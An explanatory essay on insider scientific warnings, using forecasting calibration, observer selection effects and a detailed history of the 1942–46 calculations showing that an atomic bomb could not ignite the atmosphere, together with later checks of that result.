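# Scientists who warned about their own fields: atomic weapons, atmospheric ignition, recombinant DNA, and what their record says about AI

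## How to judge a scientist's warning after the event

An insider alarm is a warning by people who work on a technology that it could cause serious harm. Physicists raised such alarms about atomic weapons in the 1930s and 1940s, molecular biologists raised them about gene splicing in the 1970s, and some AI researchers are raising them about AI now. Enough time has passed since the atomic and genetic alarms for historians to compare what the scientists feared with what happened.

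Three cases make up most of the record. In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start nuclear fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, went ahead with its first test in July 1945.

The second case concerns what governments would do with the weapon. Between 1933 and 1945, a few physicists warned that a bomb might be possible, that Germany might build it first and, later, that using it could set off an arms race. After Hiroshima was destroyed in August 1945, many more physicists gave the warning publicly and campaigned for international control of atomic energy.

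The third case is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, some of the biologists learning to do this feared that a bacterium carrying such DNA might escape and cause disease. In 1974, leading researchers called for a moratorium on the experiments that worried them most. It lasted until scientists worked out safety rules at a meeting in Asilomar, California, in 1975.

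These alarms stand out because classic research on risk found experts calmer than the public about technologies such as nuclear power. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), psychologists asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts judged it much less risky. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths in an ordinary year. Lay people also gave weight to dread and to the size of a possible disaster, and almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. However, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts see less risk than the public in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but more in medical X-rays and radon gas.

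Researchers dispute how general this pattern is. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies on the question and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. They thought that the early studies had weak methods and that the later ones didn't separate expertise from social and demographic traits that also correlate with judgements of risk. The finding about nuclear power is probably more reliable than any general claim about experts. It justifies looking closely at a physicist's fears about physics, but gives little reason to believe they are correct.

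### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who does research or engineering in the field the warning is about. By this definition, even an eminent scientist can be an outsider. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, worried in 1946 that an atomic bomb exploding under water might ignite the water, but his field was high-pressure physics and he admitted his ignorance of nuclear physics.

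Scientists' judgments of risk vary with their field and their employer. Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) and found that life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government rated those risks higher than scientists who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. The survey cannot show whether the physicists knew more or had grown used to the hazard, but it suggests that readers should consider where a scientist works when judging a warning or a reassurance.

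### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often such events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. The statistician A. P. Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. He also pointed out that calibration alone can mean little, because a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated too, without helping anyone who wants to know about tomorrow.

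People are worse at judging how likely they are to be right on questions where they get less practice, and worst when they are nearly certain. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which participants said which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but only 73% were. At odds of a million to one or more, 90% were right, which would have justified odds of only 9 to 1.

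Experts make this error too. The same chapter describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. The sample is small, but the error is in the usual direction, towards overconfidence.

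The Brier score rates forecasts on a single scale. It goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the common form for events that either happen or do not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t - o_t)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If it does happen, the first scores 0.81 and the second still scores 0.25.

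The squaring has a purpose. If the true probability is *p*, a forecast of *f* will on average score

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *f* equals *p*. So over many forecasts, nobody can gain by raising a forecast above *p* to sound prudent or lowering it below *p* to sound calm. The difficulty for historians is that this holds only over many forecasts.

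### What one quiet outcome can show

Take two forecasters before a dangerous test. One puts the chance of catastrophe at three in a million, a figure that later became attached to the ignition of the atmosphere, and the other puts it at 1%. The test goes off and nothing terrible happens. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 0.999997 and the second gave it 0.99. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the outcome favours the first forecaster over the second:

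$$\frac{0.999997}{0.99} \approx 1.01$$

Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters equally credible should now favour the first by 50.25% to 49.75%. It would take about 230 independent tests, all without a catastrophe, to bring the ratio to 10 to 1. A single catastrophe would have favoured the second forecaster by more than 3,000 to 1. The Brier score also barely distinguishes the forecasts, giving the 1% forecast 0.0001 and the other almost exactly zero.

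So the fact that the atmosphere did not ignite in 1945 is almost no evidence about whether the risk was 1% or three in a million. It is slightly stronger evidence against an estimate of 50%, which becomes about half as credible relative to the two lower estimates.

Engineers can sometimes get around this problem by counting similar cases. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, so anyone who gives a new dam a one-in-a-million chance of failing has to explain why it is so much safer than that. There is no comparable record for atmospheric ignition. The probability of a one-off event has to come from a model, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the model.

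In 1976, analysts were putting the chance of some reactor accidents at between one in ten thousand and one in a billion per reactor-year. The physicist John Holdren argued that the chance of a serious error in the analysis itself was large enough to make such small numbers meaningless. Experiments on what people leave out give him some support. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with several main branches missing. The share the students assigned to "all other problems" should have risen sixfold to account for the missing branches, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

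### Four questions to ask of a warning

"The scientists were right" and "the scientists were wrong" are both too coarse as verdicts, because a warning usually contains several claims. Four questions separate them:

1. Was the mechanism real? The process that the scientists described either could or could not occur under the conditions they had in mind, and later experiments can often settle which.
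2. Was the probability right? A real mechanism may still be very unlikely to do harm. Where the scientists gave no number, there may be nothing to score.
3. Was the warning reasonable at the time? This depends on whether the evidence then available justified it, whatever happened afterwards.
4. Did acting on it help? The answer has to count the costs of precaution as well as any harm avoided.

A single episode can get quite different marks on these. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commissioned a study of Asilomar by the researcher Katja Grace, and its summary calls the specific dangers behind the meeting "effectively nonexistent". Yet experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better with the information they had, and the meeting seems to have improved laboratory safety in general. (MIRI cautions that these conclusions had no separate vetting.)

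Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in recombinant DNA research quickly came to regret raising the remote risk of contamination in public. They attribute this to people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so even a careful discussion of a remote hazard may make it seem less remote.

### Two ways in which hindsight misleads

A self-defeating prophecy is a warning that prevents the harm it predicts and so looks mistaken later. Suppose a biologist says that laboratories have a 30% chance of causing an outbreak if they carry on as they are. In response, the laboratories adopt precautions that cut the risk by nine-tenths, to 3%, and no outbreak follows. If the forecasts are scored by squared error without allowing for the precautions, the biologist gets 0.09, far worse than the 0.0001 of a colleague who said 1% all along. But the biologist may have been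 exactly right, since the forecast was about what would happen without the precautions, which nobody observed.

Anyone whose warning did not come true can claim that precautions prevented the disaster. To support that claim, they have to show that the mechanism was real and that the precautions acted on it. The useful evidence is what the precautions could not have altered, such as direct laboratory tests of the feared organism or the record of places that never adopted the rules. The claim does not apply to atmospheric ignition, because the physicists calculated the risk and then tested the bomb, without doing anything to make the air harder to ignite. It has to be taken seriously for recombinant DNA, and it is very hard to confirm or rule out for nuclear war.

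The other distortion is the observer selection effect, which biases the record because nobody survives to record a fatal outcome. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if something sterilised the typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any remaining observers would see an unbroken history of life on their own planet.

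A toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) helps to show how strong the bias is. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs and *Q* the chance that humans survive it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that surviving observers will find a catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), only about 9% of the histories that leave survivors will include the catastrophe. Survivors who judged the danger from their own history would therefore badly underrate it. If *Q* is zero, they will find no catastrophe in their past, however large *P* is. If *Q* is close to one, as for a laboratory outbreak that kills some people but leaves most alive, the bias nearly disappears.

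Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around the selection effect by using the date of the Earth's formation. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours, and derived an upper limit of about one sterilising event per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the derivation contains a basic error. At a constant rate of catastrophe, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting any given number of years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of the rate. The limit would follow only if catastrophes were equally effective at preventing planets from forming, which is implausible for most of the mechanisms in question. Kent's objection looks sound for those mechanisms, but it does not remove the selection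 effect. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not in general cover disasters that become possible only with a new technology, such as nuclear annihilation and engineered microorganisms.

The selection effect matters little for a single bomb test, because it removes at most a likelihood ratio of 1.01, which was almost no evidence anyway. It matters more for long runs of safe tests. Two hundred and thirty safe tests would ordinarily be decent evidence against a 1% risk, but if any failure would have killed everyone, survivors would have seen 230 safe tests whatever the risk was. The remedy is to look for evidence that people could observe whether the risk was high or low. Tegmark and Bostrom point to the other planets of the solar system. None has collapsed into a black hole, and people on Earth would have survived to notice most such collapses. For atmospheric ignition,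 the nearest equivalents are laboratory measurements of how readily nuclei fuse and the great difficulty weapon designers had in starting a large fusion reaction on purpose.

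## Could an atomic bomb ignite the air? The calculation of 1942–46

The physicists feared that an atomic bomb might start nuclear fusion in the air. When two light nuclei collide hard enough, they can join or regroup into more tightly bound nuclei, releasing millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. Such collisions are rare because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, but the heat in a star makes some nuclei move fast enough to get close enough to fuse. About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, whose nuclei can also release energy this way. If a bomb made some of the nitrogen fuse, and that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

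### Teller's question at Berkeley

The physicist Edward Teller came to the question through the hydrogen bomb. In 1941 Enrico Fermi had suggested to him that the explosion of a fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, might ignite fusion in deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to judge whether a fission bomb was feasible. They included Hans Bethe, Teller and Emil Konopinski. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts that, according to tradition, the group quickly settled the question of feasibility and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb.

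Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what happened next. Teller came to the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. He said two nitrogen nuclei could collide and become oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he came back.

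Compton gave his account in a memoir, *Atomic Quest*. As *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) retells it, he met Oppenheimer's train and drove him to a holiday home on Otsego Lake in Michigan, where they concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* calls Compton's account "a little odd" because he at first suggests that the discovery of fusion prompted the meeting. Physicists had already observed fusion in the laboratory in 1934.

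Accounts also differ on why Oppenheimer went. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, writes that Oppenheimer wanted to learn how a fireball cools by radiation, on which Compton was the leading expert. Bethe remembered him simply reporting to his boss. Both could be true. More seriously, Compton remembered the question of ignition as still open, while Bethe remembered it as settled. Bethe thought Compton kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculation or the better one Konopinski did later. Compton was still quoting odds of a catastrophe in 1959.

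### What is documented and what rests on memory

Documents from 1942 support very little of this account. Oppenheimer summarised the meeting in a memorandum dated 20 August 1942, but the passages that Chadwick and colleagues describe concern bomb fuel, not the air. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on ignition in 1943, which remains unpublished. So the evidence for Bethe's 1942 calculation is mainly his own recollection 49 years later, and the evidence for the lakeside conversation is Compton's memoir.

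The record improves from 1945. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, recalled that when he saw the flash of the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, he thought for a moment that something had gone wrong and the bomb had set off fusion in the air. People at the site had been joking about that possibility minutes before. Fermi had been offering bets on it, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe said the idea never occurred to him that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

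Teller, who had first raised the alarm, wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the Trinity test, that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the earlier uncertainty look large by comparison, but he was still conceding that the case for safety had been weaker before the test.

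The official Los Alamos history in *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), written in 1946 and 1947, attributed the impossibility of ignition to "science and common sense", on the grounds that physicists understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei very well and that matter in the observable universe is generally stable.

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew by the time of the Trinity test that the atmosphere could not catch fire. That is probably true of Bethe and the people who had seen his work. But the full calculation that is now public is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test.

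### Bethe's answer: the bomb is too cool

Bethe (1946) gave the closest version of his original argument in a March article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, when the US Navy was preparing to explode atomic bombs at sea. He began with the temperature. A bomb contains many times more inert material than nuclear explosive, and all of it absorbs heat, so the air or water just outside reaches only about 1,000,000 degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20,000,000 degrees, and even there the reactions are extremely slow. Protons take several million years to use up the carbon in the sun, a rate Bethe estimated to be at least 10<sup>14</sup> times too slow for an explosion.

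Bethe's correspondents kept asking him why a star can sustain fusion when water cannot. He replied that a star is so large that radiation takes a very long time to escape, so the heat stays in, while a small volume of hot water loses its heat almost at once. He calculated that even at 20,000,000 degrees, the most probable reactions would fall short of replacing the lost heat by a factor of at least 10<sup>26</sup>.

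He also answered the objection that his argument stretched existing knowledge too far. The particles involved have less energy than those physicists normally use in the laboratory, and the theory had passed every experimental test on light nuclei at low energies. He gave less weight to the comparison with stars, because estimates of the temperature inside a star also come from theory. He concluded that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins", but he wanted a detailed study before anyone tested an improved one.

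Bethe's argument is strong because it hardly depends on the details of nitrogen, but it applies only to bombs that produce roughly the temperatures he assumed. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, a Los Alamos technician, asked the more general question of whether air could sustain fusion at any temperature at all.

### LA-602: how much energy fusion could supply

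The three men said they would exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. They first considered which gas in the air could fuel the reaction. Oxygen and the rare gases have more stable nuclei than nitrogen and would yield comparatively little energy, so they most feared a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei.

They then had to choose a cross-section, a measure, in units of area, of how likely two particles are to react when they meet. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so they used the geometric cross-section, which treats the nuclei as solid balls and counts every touch as a reaction. For nitrogen this is about 2 barns (one barn is 10<sup>-24</sup> square centimetres).

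Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had to specify how much energy each reaction released. Two nitrogen nuclei can regroup in several ways. One of the most energetic produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, or helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 MeV (million electron-volts, the usual unit of energy for single nuclei). They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, although the regrouping into oxygen and carbon that Teller had mentioned in 1942 releases only a little over 10 MeV.

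With these assumptions, the average energy that fusion supplies to each nitrogen nucleus per second is

$$\left(\frac{dE}{dt}\right)_{\text{gain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,N\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\,Q$$

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. *Q* is the 17.7 MeV, σ is the cross-section and *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature, and the half prevents each pair from counting twice. If the cross-section is always 2 barns, the gain comes to

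$$\left(\frac{dE}{dt}\right)_{\text{gain}} \approx 0.42\sqrt{T}\ \text{MeV per microsecond}$$

*T* is the temperature of the nuclei, also in MeV. Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, each nucleus would have an average energy of motion of 15 MeV and would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. Fusion would therefore need about 11 microseconds to replace the heat in the air, if none of that heat escaped.

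### The Gamow factor

A constant 2 barns ignores the repulsion between the nuclei altogether. Each nitrogen nucleus has seven protons, and pushing two of them into contact takes roughly 9 MeV. According to classical physics, nuclei with less energy than that would always bounce apart. In quantum mechanics they have a small chance of tunnelling through the barrier, which the physicist George Gamow had worked out in 1928. Well below the top of the barrier, the chance is approximately

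$$P \approx e^{-2\pi Z^2 e^2/\hbar v}$$

where *Z* is the number of protons in each nucleus (seven), the *e* in the exponent is the charge of one proton and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because the speed *v* is in the denominator, halving it squares the factor, so one chance in a million becomes one in a million million. Averaged over the speeds of nitrogen nuclei at Bethe's 1,000,000 degrees, the chance is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. This is why Bethe could dismiss the danger so quickly.

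Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation two ways, first with a cross-section of 2 barns at all energies. They then used 2 barns above the barrier and reduced that value by the Gamow factor below it. The two versions agree at very high temperatures because most collisions then have enough energy to clear the barrier.

### Was 2 barns pessimistic enough?

The gain side of the calculation depends entirely on that number, and physicists in 1946 had some reason to distrust theoretical cross-sections, because measurements of tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, had just surprised the Manhattan Project. In 1943, physicists at Purdue University measured how readily tritium fuses with deuterium. One of the experimenters recalled that the result was so large that Bethe did not believe it for a time. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 put the cross-section at a hundred times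 that for two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which the two nuclei readily form a short-lived combined nucleus. Chadwick and colleagues point out that nobody could have predicted that energy without measuring it.

An unexpected resonance of this kind in nitrogen probably would not have mattered. Quantum mechanics limits how much a single resonance can add to the cross-section, and the limit falls as the colliding particles get heavier and more energetic. It is several barns for deuterium and tritium at their resonance, but about a hundredth of a barn for two nitrogen nuclei colliding head-on at 10 MeV. Many resonances together could approach the geometric cross-section but not go far above it. At low energies the limit is higher, but electrical repulsion keeps the nuclei apart. Bethe had made a similar check for low energies and found that even the strongest possible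 resonance would fall many powers of ten short of sustaining a chain reaction.

Some indirect evidence also suggested that 2 barns was too high. Experimenters had measured how readily nitrogen reacts with neutrons and alpha particles, and even at the resonance peaks the cross-section was only about an eighth of a barn. Wiescher calls the nitrogen estimate crude but most likely a reliable upper limit, which seems fair.

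LA-602 also covers other reactions. Intense heat over the ocean might raise clouds of steam, whose hydrogen might react with nitrogen. But a proton and a nitrogen nucleus present a target of only about 1 barn, and the more energetic of the possible reactions needs nitrogen-15, a rare form of the element. Fragments from one fusion might also hit other nitrogen nuclei, but the three men found that this would not add significantly to the energy either.

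### How the hot air would lose its energy

At these temperatures, air is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off an X-ray, called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The surrounding air is largely transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region without warming the air next to it enough to help the reaction spread.

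For slow electrons, the loss per nucleus follows

$$\left(\frac{dE}{dt}\right)_{\text{loss}} \propto n_e\,Z^2\sqrt{T_e}$$

where *n*<sub>e</sub> is the number of electrons per cubic centimetre and *T*<sub>e</sub> is their temperature. The square of the charge makes nitrogen a poor fuel. A nitrogen nucleus makes passing electrons radiate 49 times as strongly as a hydrogen nucleus does, and it also brings seven electrons with it instead of one. Near 10 MeV many of the electrons move at close to the speed of light and radiate even more, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller corrected the formula for relativity.

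The electrons have a temperature of their own because they are so light. Fast fragments from a fusion share their energy easily with other nuclei, which have similar masses. A nitrogen nucleus is about 26,000 times as heavy as an electron, and it passes on only a tiny part of its energy when the two collide. So fusion heats the nuclei first, the nuclei slowly heat the electrons, and the electrons radiate the energy away. The electrons settle at the temperature where they receive energy as fast as they lose it:

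$$\text{energy passed from nuclei to electrons} = \text{energy radiated by electrons}$$

For each nuclear temperature, the three men solved this for the electron temperature, which was considerably lower, and used it to calculate the rate of energy loss. Assuming a single temperature for everything would have been simpler, but it would have made the electrons hotter and the losses larger, so the more careful treatment made the air look easier to ignite.

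LA-602 rules out the possibility that a large enough fireball could trap its own radiation, as a star does. At a temperature of 1 MeV, a cubic centimetre of radiation in balance with hot matter would hold more than a hundred billion times as much energy as all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air could release by fusing, so the reaction could never supply enough energy to fill the fireball with such radiation.

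### The safety factor

The result of the comparison is the safety factor, the rate at which heated air loses energy divided by the rate at which fusion supplies it:

$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{(dE/dt)_{\text{loss}}}{(dE/dt)_{\text{gain}}}$$

If this factor ever fell below 1, air would have an ignition temperature, above which it could heat itself. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found no such temperature. At low temperatures the factor is very large, because hardly any nuclei get through the barrier. It then drops quickly as the air gets hotter, and just beyond 10 MeV it reaches a low of about 1.6, which they called "disquieting".

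The margin of 1.6 applies at about 116 billion degrees, more than 100,000 times hotter than the air in Bethe's estimate, and already includes the exaggerated cross-section and energy release. It therefore does not mean that Trinity came within 60% of igniting the atmosphere. For the reaction to break even at that temperature, nitrogen would have had to react 1.6 times as readily as if every contact between two nuclei led to fusion. If the true cross-section were half a barn, the factor would be 6.4. Converting the margin into a probability would also require estimating how likely each assumption was to be wrong, which the three men did not attempt.

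### How much air would have to burn

Ignition would also have required heating a large enough region to 10 MeV. If the region were too small, the fragments of each fusion would escape before heating the air inside it. In air that hot, an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy, so LA-602 uses 57 metres as the radius of the smallest sphere that could keep a substantial part of the energy produced.

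The energy needed to heat that sphere is easy to work out:

1. The sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres, or 7.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> cubic centimetres.
2. Air has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> nuclei per cubic centimetre, counting oxygen as well as nitrogen, so the sphere contains about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup>.
3. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of one and a half times that, or 15 MeV. The total is 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV, or about 10<sup>20</sup> joules.
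4. A megaton of TNT is 4.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> joules, so the nuclei alone need about 23,000 megatons.

Trinity released about 20 kilotons. Heating the air enough to ignite it would have taken more than a million such bombs, even if all their energy had gone into the nuclei of the air and none into the electrons. A fission bomb turns most of its energy into radiation, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1% could go into heating the air that much. On that estimate, it would have taken more than a hundred million bombs.

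This is the most reassuring part of the analysis, at least for 1945, because it does not depend on the cross-section for nitrogen fusion. Even if the physicists had badly misjudged how readily nitrogen fuses at 10 MeV, the bomb could not have heated enough air to that temperature for the mistake to matter.

The margin is smaller if the nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen. These nuclei carry more charge than an alpha particle and stop sooner, so a sphere about 7 metres in radius would be enough. The volume shrinks by a factor of 540, and the energy needed for the nuclei falls to about 43 megatons. That is still about 2,000 times Trinity's yield, but less than the 50 megatons of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested, by the Soviet Union in 1961. No bomb could put all its energy into a sphere of air that small, and this reaction also releases less energy, which would raise the lowest safety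 factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. Still, the required size of the sphere is much weaker protection against hydrogen bombs than against the bombs of 1945.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller saw that hydrogen bombs might also be worse because deuterium nuclei have too little charge to make electrons radiate efficiently. A bomb burning deuterium would therefore keep more of its energy in fast particles, which could then heat the air.

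### Compton scattering and the remaining doubts

The fireball of a very large bomb would lose energy in one more way. X-rays escape from a small fireball, but in a large one many of them hit electrons on the way out, and because the electrons are so hot, the X-rays usually gain energy from the collision. This process, the reverse of Compton scattering, drains the electrons faster than bremsstrahlung alone. In ordinary air an X-ray would travel 40 metres or more between such collisions, so the effect becomes important once the burning region is about a hundred metres across, which is tiny compared with the depth of the atmosphere. The three men concluded that this extra loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible, whatever the size of the bomb.

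LA-602 is less categorical at the end. Its argument about Compton scattering treats the burning as a simple flat front moving through the air, and it admits the distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. This can't have been much of a worry for Trinity, since a burning front of any shape would first have needed air hot enough for nitrogen to fuse. The reservation was more reasonable for bombs that nobody had yet designed.

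They also pointed out that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a global catastrophe through the shock to the ground and radioactive contamination. The energy involved supports this, since fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres in the way they assumed would release about 1.5 million megatons.

The last caveat was about the evidence. They judged it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. The missing evidence was mostly about how much energy fusion would release. Wiescher reports that wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame, on how electrons and X-rays interact with matter, had supported Compton's estimates of the energy losses. But no one fired nitrogen nuclei at each other to see how often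 they fused until Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the purpose in the early 1950s.

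## How the ignition calculation held up, and what odds it justified

The Oak Ridge measurements showed that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had overstated the danger, as they had meant to. According to Wiescher and Langanke, two nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 assumed, so the true safety factor never falls as low as 1.6. The experimenters also measured the fusion of oxygen nuclei, because some scientists had wondered whether a hydrogen bomb could burn the oxygen in seawater. Alexander Zucker, one of the young experimenters, noted that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered.

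In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, according to a comment by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Breit's group improved some of the methods but reached essentially the same conclusion. Wellerstein doubts that Teller expected danger, but Teller evidently thought his own 1946 report was worth checking.

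### Where "three in a million" came from

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage quoted by Inside Science, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporising the earth had proved to be "more than approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figure was slightly less, so the project continued.

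In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept. Later writers treated this limit as the physicists' estimate of the risk, and some also got the number wrong. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, which is about a ninth of Buck's figure.

Buck may not have reported even the limit correctly. Bethe said she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so parts of the interview may not have taken place. She also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting three chances in a million. Neither Bethe's 1946 article nor LA-602 contains a probability of ignition. Buck's figure is therefore poor evidence of what anyone calculated before the Trinity test.

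### The dispute of 1975–76

Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the figure in the November 1975 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He described a runaway reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melt the planet to its core. He wanted someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer.

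Bethe replied in the same journal: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Like Dudley, he opposed nuclear war, but he thought there were enough good reasons to do so without adding a false one. Dudley conceded some points, then gave more emphasis to the idea that ordinary hydrogen in the sea might fuse. Bethe had answered this in 1946, writing that even at the centre of a star, hydrogen nuclei fuse so rarely that the supply lasts for billions of years, which is at least 10<sup>17</sup> times too slow for an explosion.

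Much of Dudley's physics was confused, but his request for a new calculation was reasonable. The US government's energy research agency asked the Livermore weapons laboratory for its opinion, and the laboratory's director replied with new computer results. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes models deliberately built to favour ignition.

For the atmosphere, the Livermore scientists assumed that nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to overcome their repulsion fused five times as readily as the geometric cross-section allows. They also kept the cross-section at a full barn down to energies at which repulsion actually prevents almost all fusion. They then calculated the effect of releasing 375 megatons in a small fraction of a microsecond. The air stopped reacting after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

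For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton explosion and more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion in the water added 0.006%, or about 30 kilotons. The fusion rate depends on the square of the concentration, so in real seawater the extra energy would have been about 20,000 times smaller, or roughly a ton and a half of TNT. The reaction did not spread even through pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen.

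Batzel also reported progress on the two weaknesses that LA-602 had admitted. One was the lack of measurements. By 1974, experimenters had measured reactions between nitrogen nuclei near the energy at which they come close enough to fuse, and the rate fell at lower energies much as Gamow's theory predicts. This drop matters more than the exact size of the cross-section, because a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the Gamow factor makes fusion extremely rare.

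The other weakness was the possibility of a more complex kind of burning. J. R. McNally had proposed chains in which the products of one reaction would cause the next. Batzel replied that the measured cross-sections for the chain McNally thought most dangerous were more than ten times too small to sustain it. The particles supposed to carry the chain would also slow down quickly, and other reactions would absorb them.

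Two Livermore physicists, Weaver and Wood, then worked out more generally what a burning wave would need to travel any distance through an atmosphere or ocean (*Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, 1979). They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans of the Earth could sustain one "under any circumstances".

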